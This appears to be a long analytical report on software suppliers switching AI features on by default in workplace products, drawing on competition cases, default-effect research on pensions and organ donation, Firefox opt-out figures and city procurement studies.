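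Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked Microsoft's competitors about how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office. The Commission usually keeps such investigations confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of this one concerns AI.

The main European precedent concerns Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program. Slack, a rival, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with Office. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft, including one to sell versions of its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price. The CMA notes that Microsoft has applied the commitments worldwide, though nobody can enforce them in the UK. Microsoft also has obligations on defaults and user choice under the EU's Digital Markets Act, but its designation under that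 law covers Windows, not Office.

In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta for bundling its AI assistant with WhatsApp without users having asked for it. WhatsApp is mainly a consumer product, but office administrators can also find that a supplier has added AI features they didn't ask for.

### What competition and consumer law can do

A remedy like the one for Teams could restore part of the deployment decision. If Microsoft had to sell Microsoft 365 with and without Copilot, at visibly different prices, an organisation would have to choose between them. Someone would have to justify the difference in cost, and might ask what the AI was for. Conduct requirements could go further, because the CMA can impose them to prevent future harm without first proving that harm has occurred. The CMA has suggested that these requirements could cover setup screens,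 prompts and the information customers receive.

But the law allows conduct requirements only for fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA could require Microsoft to present a rival's assistant as prominently as Copilot, but an organisation could still choose between the two without testing either. The CMA also wants more companies to offer AI in business software, so a successful intervention may bring more AI features into workplaces.

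These powers also apply to few suppliers. A small company that sells payroll software can add AI and switch it on for every customer while remaining far below the threshold for strategic market status. Competition cases are also slow. The Teams dispute took five years to settle, whereas administrators had 15 days to refuse OpenAI's models in Copilot.

Consumer law can apply to smaller firms and get people their money back, but the Australian and British cases concern what Microsoft told home subscribers about plans and prices. If Microsoft had described the Classic plan in its first email, the ACCC would have had no case of this kind, regardless of how well Copilot worked. An AI feature can be unreliable even if it is fairly priced, clearly described and open to competition.

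## Why people keep the setting they are given

Research on defaults gives good reason to think that many customers won't switch off AI features they don't want, which makes competition and consumer law more important. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied defaults in pensions, organ donation and savings accounts, comparing people who had to opt in with similar people who had to opt out. An office email program is a different context, but people face the same choice between accepting what somebody else has set and making an effort to change it.

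### What happens when the default changes

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began enrolling new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace pension plan that earlier employees had had to sign up for. The company put 3% of each new employee's pay into a cautious money market fund unless the employee chose otherwise. Participation among new hires rose by about 50 percentage points, to 86%. A substantial fraction of them kept both the contribution rate and the fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. So the default affected how much people saved and where they invested it, as well as whether they joined. Somebody who might have joined at 6% after a few months could stay at 3% for years.

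The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that many people have no settled view on becoming a donor and form one when asked, so the form of the question affects the answer. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, and when the default was to be a donor, 82% kept it, although changing the answer took only one click. With no default, 79% chose to donate.

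European countries differed even more. In the four opt-in countries that Johnson and Goldstein compared, between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to donate their organs. In the opt-out countries, about 86% or more counted as donors because they had never objected. The gap in actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities.

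Doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent, and families may object. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, and recommends investing in the health services that recover organs. Explicit consent seems to count for more than silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures from 2010 to 2012, in which recovery rates among medically suitable brain-dead patients were 33 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered. Some of that gap may exist because people who register tend to have willing families.

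Countries and companies differ in many ways besides their defaults, so a randomised experiment is more convincing. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone company, which opened a savings account for each of 949 employees. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at either zero or 5% of salary. It also decided whether the company would add nothing, 25% or 50% to what the employee saved over six months. Employees could change their contribution to anything between zero and 10% of salary by telling the human resources department in person, by phone, by email or by text message. The table shows the share who were contributing after two months.

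| Company's match | Default contribution of 0% | Default contribution of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

Without a match, almost nobody whose default was zero began saving, but nearly half of those who started at 5% kept contributing. Across all the groups, the 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% match did. Even with a 50% match, 43% of employees whose default was zero contributed nothing.

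*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average, but results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no statistically significant effect in ten, and the opposite of the intended effect in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people have weaker preferences about products.

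### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Researchers usually give three explanations for these effects. Changing a setting takes effort, including the effort of deciding what one wants. People may read the default as a recommendation from somebody who knows better. They may also treat it as a reference point, so that leaving it feels like giving something up, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains. An employee who finds AI summaries in her inbox might keep them because she can't find the right menu, because she assumes her employer approved them, or because they already feel like part of her email.

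Employees in the Afghan experiment had little reason to see the default as a recommendation, because they knew that a lottery had picked it. Only 6 of 472 actively chose to contribute 5%; more might have done so if they had thought the company was recommending it. The default still had its 40-point effect. A default can therefore have a large effect without looking like advice, though the effect may be larger when it does.

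Changing the rate also took little physical effort, since a text message was enough. The harder part seems to have been deciding how much to save. Once employees had stopped changing their rates, Blumenstock and colleagues tried several ways to get them to reconsider. Phone surveys about their finances led fewer than 1% to switch, and text messages with their current rate and the number to call led fewer than 3% to switch. Offering a consultation with a human resources officer led 11.5% to switch. Of the 54 employees who switched during the consultation, 47 had asked the officer to work out what they would save at different rates.

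Jachimowicz and colleagues found almost the reverse. Two trained raters scored each study on how far its design made the default look like a recommendation, look like the status quo, and easier to keep than to leave. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or the status quo, while ease made no detectable difference. The result for ease is weak evidence, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary this. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began requiring a notarised statement, which probably affected how many people refused.

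Reference points are the hardest of these explanations to test. If the Afghan employees had taken their usual take-home pay as the reference point, those who started at 5% with no match should have stopped contributing, but 36% of them kept contributing exactly 5%. Blumenstock and colleagues couldn't rule out that employees immediately adopted the lottery's result as their new reference point.

Defaults also seem to matter less when people take longer to decide. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that the advantage of being the default was then trivial or absent, though this is little help when nobody considers the setting.

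### A rule for when people switch

A simple rule combines effort with impatience. Let B be the benefit a person will get later from changing a setting, and c the effort it takes today. Let β (beta), a number below 1, be the weight she gives to later benefits compared with immediate ones. She changes the setting only if

βB > c

Suppose the benefit of switching (B) is 100, the effort (c) is 80, and the weight a person gives today to later benefits (β) is 0.7. Switching is worthwhile, because the benefit exceeds the effort by 20. But today the benefit feels like only 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is less than the effort, so she leaves the setting alone.

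Economists call this present bias, and it explains how somebody can intend to change a setting for months without doing it. If she thinks about switching next week, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so she discounts both, which gives 0.7 × (100 − 80) = 14. That is better than never switching, which is worth zero, or switching today, which feels like a loss of 10. She therefore plans to switch next week, but when next week comes, the effort is immediate again and she puts it off. A person who doesn't foresee this can postpone the change indefinitely while believing that she is about to make it.

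A small change in the effort required can determine whether someone changes the setting. With these values of B and β, anyone for whom the effort is between 70 and 100 keeps the setting against her own interest. If the supplier moved the switch to a more obvious place and cut the effort from 80 to 65, she would change the setting. If it then added a confirmation screen and a warning that raised the effort to 75, she would keep the setting.

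Blumenstock and colleagues used this rule in their analysis and tested it by measuring each employee's present bias through choices between sums of money on different dates. About 41% gave less weight to later rewards in the way the rule describes. Employees near the patient end of the range were 9 percentage points less likely to keep their default than those near the impatient end. That fits the rule, but the difference is modest beside a 40-point default effect, and many patient employees also kept the default. The researchers also offered consultations either immediately or a week later. Slightly more employees accepted the delayed version, 79% against 73%, though the difference could have been chance. One employee said he had been meaning to change his rate for six months and had never found time to think it through.

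The rule applies only if people know about the setting. Roshan gave every employee an hour's training and sent a text message each payday showing how much had gone into savings. But an administrator who misses a notice in Microsoft's Message Center cannot compare the effort of changing a setting with the benefit.

It also assumes that the person who makes the effort gets the benefit. In an organisation, an administrator might spend an afternoon investigating an AI feature that slightly annoys 200 colleagues but doesn't bother her. The colleagues would gain more in total than she would lose, but her own B is close to zero. She may still do it if somebody has made it part of her job.

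### When an active choice beats a default

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large US financial company that had found an alternative to defaults by accident. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days of starting work, stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k). About 95% returned the form, probably because it came in a packet with others that the law required. The company then switched, for convenience, to a system in which new employees had to phone if they wanted to join. It did not expect the change to affect saving.

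After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The second group took thirty months to reach 69%. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, because the first group chose savings rates similar, on average, to the second group's after thirty months.

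This was not a randomised experiment. When the company changed systems, it also added investment funds and let employees borrow from their pensions. Carroll and colleagues argue that these changes made the plan more attractive to the second group, so the true effect of requiring a choice may have been larger than 28 points. They couldn't separate that effect from the effect of switching from paper to telephone.

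An active choice requires effort from everybody, including people who would have been happy with the default. Suppose 100 people each have an on-off setting. Sixty would be better off with it on and forty with it off, by 100 each. Finding and changing the setting takes effort of 80. With β at 0.7, people count the benefit of 100 as only 70 when they decide, so nobody changes it. Default-on leaves forty people with the wrong setting, a total loss of 4,000, and default-off leaves sixty, a loss of 6,000. If an on-screen question cuts the effort of choosing to 30, asking everyone brings the total loss to 3,000, which is lower than under either default.

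The answer changes if most people want the same setting. If ninety of the hundred want it on, default-on loses only 1,000, and asking everyone wastes their time. The answer also changes if people don't know what suits them. In the original example, if one person in five answers wrongly, the mistakes add 2,000 to the loss from asking, bringing it to 5,000, and default-on is better.

Carroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a fuller model, in which the effort of switching varies over time and people can wait for a convenient moment. They favour an active choice when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, and a default when most people want the same thing or when whoever sets the default understands the decision better than the people it affects. So they would ask employees to choose how much to save but give them a default for how to invest it. In a 2005 working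 paper, they add that the case for an active choice is stronger when people don't foresee their own procrastination.

In their model, a planner who wants what is best for employees chooses the default. A supplier choosing the default for its own product also wants to sell subscriptions, and may know very little about what a particular customer does. This makes the case for leaving the decision to somebody better informed much weaker.

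Some people don't choose even when they are required to. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the use of defaults in public policy, speculated that required choice could produce as many registered organ donors as presumed consent. The online experiment supports them, with rates of 79% under required choice and 82% under presumed consent. But when Virginia required residents to answer, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided, and the state still needed a rule for them. The financial company's rule was to treat an employee who never returned the form as having declined, though it did not advertise this.

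### How far to trust the averages

Journals tend to publish experiments that work, so an average of published results can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias in their estimate that defaults have an effect of 0.68 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical spread between people's choices. One test suggested that eight studies with larger-than-average effects were missing, and that including them would raise the estimate to 0.80. Another found no clear sign of bias. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results differ this much.

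In 2022 researchers disagreed about how well nudges work. Nudges are techniques, including defaults, that change how people encounter a choice without changing the options or prices. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with defaults among the stronger techniques. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how journals select results, and the estimate fell to 0.04. But they judged the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults, and accepted that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

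*RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos and also from 2022, uses the full records of two organisations that test nudges for US governments, including unpublished trials. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar studies in academic journals. Selective publication accounted for much of the difference. But hardly any of the government trials changed a default. Most tested letters, emails and other messages, so they are better evidence about reminders, which also did little in Afghanistan.

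Publication bias is a poor explanation for the Afghan result because Blumenstock and colleagues registered the trial and the effect was about 13 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate might vary by chance. The published average for defaults is probably somewhat too high, but the wide variation is a bigger problem for predicting what will happen with a new product. The average of 58 studies on other subjects can't be used to predict whether a supplier that switches on an AI feature will keep nearly all its users or lose a large share of them.

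### Why the effects can fade

Even when people keep a default, it may have little effect on the result they wanted. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) examined automatic pension enrolment at three large firms. More employees saved, which raised total savings, but many stayed at a low contribution rate in a cautious fund, which reduced them. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

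James Choi and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with *Smaller than We Thought?*, using data from nine pension plans. They accounted for employees who changed jobs, often before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and for those who withdrew their savings on leaving. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. Increasing contributions every year by default added only about 0.3%, partly because many employees opted out of the increases.

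In Afghanistan, Roshan ended the match after six months and required every employee to choose whether to continue saving. Among those whose default had been 5%, about 50% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those whose default had been zero. Most of the original 40-point gap disappeared once everyone had to decide. The other 10 points apparently remained because the default had changed what some employees wanted. Those who had started at 5% were more likely to say they could afford to save.

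It is hard to judge a default by asking people afterwards whether they like it. An employee who has had AI summaries for six months may want to keep them, even though she would never have asked for them. She may have found them useful, or she may have stopped reading the full threads.

### When a company dislikes the default

In the pension and savings studies, the employer was generally content for people to keep the default. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis considered what happens when the company that administers a default would prefer people to switch away from it. She examined a US rule that, since 2010, has required banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. The default is therefore no overdraft and no fee. But banks earned a great deal from the fees and had many opportunities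 to ask customers to opt in.

Willis argued that a company in this position can use the usual causes of default effects to move people off the default. It can make opting in easy, for instance with a button on a cash machine, make refusing tiresome by asking again, and recommend opting in. It can also describe the default as a loss, as banks did when they warned customers that their cards might fail at the till. Some customers opted in because they thought it would save them a fee, although a declined card payment usually cost nothing. People who often overdrew, and so had the most to lose in fees, were especially likely to opt in.

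Repeated requests change the calculation in the switching rule. If each refusal takes 5 units of effort and the bank asks twenty times, a customer who keeps refusing uses 100 units, while one who agrees the first time uses only 5. A customer who is fairly sure she doesn't want the service might still agree just to stop the requests.

Her argument applies when a company has a strong interest in getting customers to change a default, regular contact with them, and customers who are unsure what they want. Many AI suppliers meet these conditions. If a law required AI features to start switched off, a supplier could put a prompt beside the inbox every morning until the employee said yes. The law would probably need to limit how often the supplier could ask and what it could say. An administrator who can lock the setting for a whole organisation is harder to persuade with repeated prompts, because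 the supplier can't rely on catching each employee in a hurry.

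## How many people switch AI features off

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published a rare count of how many people turn AI features off when a single control lets them. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser shortly before he became Mozilla's chief executive. Users objected so strongly that he sped up work on a control to turn it off. FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that the control would arrive with Firefox 148, from 24 February 2026. The control is in the desktop browser's settings and can block all current and future generative AI features at once, or only some of them.

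About 1% of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch, and 3% turned off specific features, according to *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026). Users were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, and most people found translation useful.

### What the Firefox figures could mean

The other 96% may like the features, not care about them, or not know the control exists. The Next Web suggested that most people who had asked for a way to turn AI off either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading the figures as a sign that people love AI.

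The published figures are consistent with very different reactions from users. If only 5% of users ever opened the page with the control, four out of five of them turned something off, which would be a strong rejection. If 80% of users opened the page, only one in twenty of them turned anything off, and most were content or indifferent.

Mozilla could find out which is closer to the truth by counting how many people opened the page. It could also show the control to a random sample of users. If many of them then switched AI off, the published figure was low because people didn't know about the control. Mozilla could remove the features for another random sample and see how many people tried to get them back, which would help show whether users like the features or just don't care about them.

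Firefox is also a weak test of how people respond to AI that is on by default. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* quotes Jake Archibald, a Mozilla employee, who wrote before the launch that all AI features would "also be opt-in". If Mozilla kept to that, many people who did not use the control had never started a generative feature and had little to switch off. Gmail, by contrast, shows its summary whether or not the user asks for it.

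### An experiment with search engines

The best causal evidence on software defaults comes from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues' *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). In spring 2024, they recruited US desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension installed for two months, about 96% of whom used Google at the start.

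The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. Switching can therefore be very rare even when everyone has to choose, so the Firefox figures could reflect real preferences. Among the much smaller number of Bing users, 14% switched to Google.

The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, these users got no more money and no instructions to switch back. Among those who had switched, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. These users had changed the setting themselves, so they knew where to find it.

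Of the people who stayed with Bing, 38% told the researchers they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. These figures suggest that after two months roughly a fifth of the people who had switched were using Bing out of inertia, and nearly as many because they liked it. If a supplier reported that almost half its users had kept a feature, their reasons could be similarly mixed.

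A further group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched chose to keep Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose it without having tried it. This supports the suppliers' argument that people can't judge a feature they have never used.

But requiring a choice also made a difference. A month into the experiment, Bing had about 40% of searches in the group that was free to forget about the setting, compared with 22% in the group that had to choose. Some of that gap arose because more people in the first group accepted the two-day offer, and much of the rest was probably due to inattention.

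Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching took negligible effort but that 34% of users never paid attention to the choice. If the same is true of AI features, asking users on screen would help more than a clearer settings menu.

Allcott and colleagues' model also predicts that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points, but would cost the average consumer the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would end up using a search engine they liked less. If browsers started with Bing and asked users to choose later, Google's share would fall by 15 points and consumers would be about as well off as before. A supplier could similarly switch on an AI feature for a month and then require a choice between keeping it and turning it off. This would suit a drafting tool better than a feature that sends clients' data to another company, because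 turning the feature off later can't undo the transfer.

The participants were paid survey-takers with more education than the average American adult, choosing between two similar products. They also knew what they were giving up when they moved to Bing, whereas an employee who joins a company after it has received AI summaries has never used its email without them.

### What administrators do

The search experiment probably left out computers managed by employers, and Allcott and colleagues say it may therefore understate how hard it is to change an institution's default. The closest evidence on organisations concerns multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password.

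Microsoft reported in 2023 that it had struggled for years to get business customers to use this check. In 2017, after several promotional campaigns, only 0.7% of monthly users had it. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and the figure rose to 1.8% over the next year. In 2019 Microsoft switched it on by default for new tenants, and more than 80% of them left it on. From 2022 it did the same for some existing tenants, and more than 94% kept it.

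These figures come from Microsoft's internal data, and the early ones count users while the later ones count tenants. Microsoft also chose which existing tenants to include. Weinert (2022), writing as Microsoft's director of identity security in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, said that the rollout targeted customers that hadn't changed any security settings since they began using the service, and that many companies have no IT team. The targeted customers' administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. According to a Microsoft marketing page, the 94% refers to customers on free tenants. The figure therefore describes the organisations least likely to have somebody who would refuse, and large companies with security staff may behave differently.

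It is hard to say whether organisations would keep AI features at the same rate as the login check. The case for the login check was much stronger, since Weinert reported that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it. There is no comparable agreement about AI summaries, so more administrators might turn them off. But the login check interrupted people's work and required every employee to register, which gave administrators a reason to turn it off. Staff can ignore an AI button, so administrators have less reason to remove it. Small organisations with no IT staff will probably keep most AI features for that reason.

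A professional administrator has advantages over somebody choosing a pension. She knows where the settings are, and reading notices is part of her job. She can also adopt a general rule, such as switching off every new AI feature until somebody has reviewed it, so she doesn't have to consider each one afresh.

But the administrator is choosing for other people and may not know what they want. If she switches a feature off, colleagues who liked it can blame her. If she leaves it on and it causes trouble, she can point out that the supplier switched it on. These incentives favour keeping the supplier's default, even if she is conscientious and understands the product well.

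More time and information might help her. When Microsoft introduced a later set of login policies in 2023, it gave administrators 90 days to review them before they took effect, compared with the 15 days she had for OpenAI's models in Copilot. During the 90 days, the system logged what each policy would have done without enforcing it, so administrators could see which staff it would affect.

### Features that are on but unused

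People can leave a feature on without using it. A company can leave Copilot on for 500 employees when only 50 ever open it. The other 450 may have no opinion about the default because they have never noticed it.

It is hard to tell from published figures how many people switch AI features off, because suppliers count different things. Foley (2026), of Directions on Microsoft, reported in January that "multiples more" people used the free Copilot Chat than had a paid Copilot seat. UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* reports that paid seats had passed 30 million by Microsoft's results for the quarter to June 2026, double the January figure and equal to about 7% of the business subscribers Microsoft had then. The seat count measures what employers have bought, and an employer may buy a seat for somebody who never uses it.

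In October, Microsoft's chief executive said that daily Copilot users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Millward (2026) points out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the company didn't disclose the number of users. A fivefold rise could take Copilot from one million daily users to five million, or from four million to twenty million. These figures are good evidence that use is growing quickly, but they don't show what share of people with access use Copilot.

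An organisation can also misread its own records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) notes that many of the Copilot events in Microsoft's audit logs are automatic, such as when Word summarises a document. An administrator who sees thousands of events might conclude that staff depend on Copilot, when many of them only opened a file. The same problem affects much larger figures. More than 2 billion people encounter AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). This figure measures exposure, because the answers are part of Google's ordinary search page.

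A randomised trial gives a better idea of how many people use AI features. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave half of 6,000 workers access to an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email. The average saving across everyone with access was 1.4 hours. If access made no difference to people who didn't use the tool, these figures imply that a little under half the workers with access used it. The trial ran during the tool's first year, so the share may be higher now.

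### The missing experiment on AI defaults

No published experiment appears to have randomly switched an AI feature on for some people and off for others, then let them change the setting. *Measuring AI Adoption Across Randomized Nudges* (Ahmad, Fourney and Horvitz, 2025) describes a registered field experiment that varies the message introducing an AI feedback tool, but not the tool's default. Suppliers may have run such tests privately.

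The closest published study, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States to different versions of Google for two weeks. One group saw the normal results page, while another had a browser extension that hid AI Overviews. On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search if they saw it and 0.61 times if the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction in clicks at 39.8% in a summary for ProMarket.

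Yet more than 95% of people in each group either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure, and removing the Overviews didn't affect how satisfied people were with their searches. Indifference is therefore a plausible explanation for low opt-out rates. The findings also show that an AI feature can change how people work without them forming an opinion of it. An employee could stop opening the original emails because of the summaries and still say in a survey that nothing had changed.

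People reacted more strongly when AI replaced the product they were used to. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many left the study early, which meant losing a bonus, or installed other extensions to get around the change. How people react to a summary above an email thread may therefore not predict well how strongly they would resist an assistant that replaces the inbox.

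A supplier could run the missing experiment on its own customers by randomly assigning organisations to default-on, default-off or an active choice, and recording a year later which had the feature on. To explain the default effect as well as measure its size, it would also need to count how often staff used the feature deliberately and ask administrators whether they knew about the setting.

### Why opt-out rates and surveys differ

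Enzor-DeMeo cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The same survey found that the share of adults using chatbots had grown from a third to roughly half in two years. Given these figures, a 1% opt-out rate can look like proof that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

But the survey asked about companies in general, while the Firefox control affects only one browser. A person can distrust the AI industry and still like having Firefox translate a Norwegian news site. She may also see little point in turning the features off as a protest, since it wouldn't change how other companies behave. The two figures also describe different groups, since many American adults don't use Firefox and many of its users aren't American.

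Even a survey that asked people whether they wanted less AI in their software would probably find more opposition than opt-out rates show. Answering takes a few seconds, whereas opting out means finding the control in every product. The difference would be largest among people with a mild dislike of AI, who would say so if asked but wouldn't search for the settings. Surveys can also miss how strongly people feel. If 1% of 100 million users opt out, that is a million people, enough to generate a lot of angry feedback even though they are a small minority.

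The design of a product can also keep its opt-out rate low. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of manipulative design, gives examples of applications that let people dismiss an AI feature only temporarily, with wording such as "ignore for the moment". It also found that turning off an AI feature on Google Play was not permanent. Someone who repeatedly refuses such a feature and then gives up would appear in the supplier's figures as having kept it.

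## Why purchasing and risk reviews do not start

An administrator who leaves a new AI feature on may assume that somebody else will review it. Many organisations have buyers, lawyers, security staff and privacy officers to do this, but they usually start a review only after a trigger such as a new supplier, new spending, a new contract, a request from staff or a new use of data. A feature added to existing software may involve only the last of these.

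### What an added feature sets off

Checks on new suppliers don't apply to Gmail's AI summaries, because the summaries come from Google, which the customer approved when it bought Workspace. Such checks can also miss a new company when one becomes involved. After OpenAI became a subprocessor for Copilot, a finance department's list of suppliers would have been the same in August as in June.

Spending checks rarely prompt a review either, because nobody has to approve spending on the AI itself. An added feature often costs nothing extra, or the supplier includes it in a price increase for the whole product, as Google did with Gemini.

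A contract negotiation is a better opportunity for review, since the lawyers can ask what the product does with the company's data. But if a company signs for three years in January and the supplier adds AI in March, the next negotiation may be almost three years away. A supplier may also be able to change its standard terms online without the customer signing anything.

Staff also have no need to request AI features that are already switched on. An employee who wants a new program usually has to ask the IT department for it, but when an AI button appears in her inbox, the department may not hear from her unless she wants it removed.

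The summaries do create a new use of data. Gmail used to deliver, store and filter a client's email, and now a model also reads and summarises it. An organisation's privacy rules may well require an assessment before anyone uses data for a new purpose. But of the changes that trigger a review, this is the hardest to see from outside. A new supplier sends an invoice and a new contract needs a signature, whereas a change in data use happens on the supplier's servers. The law firm Marks & Clerk gives the example of a note-taking app that starts sending transcripts to another company's language model to produce action items. Users see the action items, but the only explanation of where the transcript went may be in a list of software updates.

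Somebody also has to recognise the change as a new use. An administrator could reasonably think that summarising email is part of providing email, especially if the text never leaves the supplier, and so not mention it to the privacy officer. Internet and Technology Law's *The Importance of Opting In* warns that a company in this position may misinform its regulator about how it handles data. The article cites no case, but a form that was accurate when filed could plausibly become wrong once the supplier switches on a new feature.

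### How seven US cities buy AI

The most detailed evidence on these triggers comes from local government, where purchasing rules are unusually formal. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates that they could get.

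A full purchase had six common steps, though not every city followed all of them. The steps included a request for proposals, in which the city set out its needs, then scoring and a contract. For one IT purchase, ten employees scored each proposal on several criteria and then met to choose three suppliers for live demonstrations. Some cities also needed council approval for every contract. Each step gave someone a chance to ask whether the product worked and how it might affect residents.

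Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquired most of their AI in other ways. Employees could buy anything below a certain price with a purchasing card, use free tools, or accept donated software from companies and universities. A city could also "piggyback" on a contract another government had negotiated, often without adding its own terms.

One procurement director said the price thresholds existed to "triage risk" by dollar value. Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI, though it works for desks and school buses, where the main danger is wasting money. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier.

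The purchasing route also affected who knew about the AI. One IT leader said his department struggled to find out about purchases below the threshold before they were made. One employee said their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues there said it had. Another city avoided this problem by sending even donated software through a central review.

Three of the cities had created a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and IT staff assessed the risks. This let them review free and cheap tools that the purchasing department would never have seen. Low-risk tools could get quick approval, and some cities required regular monitoring or public reporting for high-risk ones. One city ran its review through its central purchasing system, and an employee there was "pretty confident" that it would catch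 any AI.

But these reviews still started when an employee wanted to acquire something. If a supplier added AI to software the city already had, the addition would probably go unreviewed unless somebody noticed it and opened a ticket. This is an inference. Johnson and colleagues documented the gap for cheap and free tools, but did not test whether the reviews caught added features.

The interviews include cases where suppliers introduced AI under existing contracts and cities objected. Two interviewees described suppliers that refused to let them opt out of new AI features. Six had struggled to disable AI in software their cities depended on, such as office programs. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Somebody had noticed the feature in all these cases, so the interviews can't show how many features went unnoticed.

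Reviewing AI before buying it helps because the organisation can still decline it. An IT director in a city with a mandatory AI review asked a supplier for basic information about its model's performance. The supplier called the information proprietary, and she declined to buy the product. If she had received the same answer about a new feature in the city's existing email system, she would have had to accept the feature, find a way to switch it off or replace the system.

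Even when a city reviews a product before buying it, the review may not stop the purchase. In some cities the reviewers had no power to do so, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. The sample leans towards large cities, which the researchers reached largely through personal contacts. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared, so the typical US city may have weaker controls than these seven.

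### AI inside purchases not labelled as AI

A review can miss AI even during a full purchase. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. They also spoke to officials who had seen the checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore.

One official described the purchase of a case management system meant to help caseworkers evaluate welfare claims. Nobody planned for AI when the purchase began, but the product turned out to use AI to set the order in which caseworkers saw the claims, which could affect the outcomes. By then the purchase had passed the point where the AI checks would have started, and the process had no step for going back.

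This case is closer to a default-on feature than a cheap chatbot is, because the AI came inside a product that the agency wanted for something else. But it was easier to catch than a default-on feature, because the agency was still buying the product, with reviewers at work and a supplier that wanted the contract. When a supplier adds AI two years later, the reviewers have moved on to other purchases. The evidence for this case is one official's account, and Zick and colleagues don't estimate how common such cases are.

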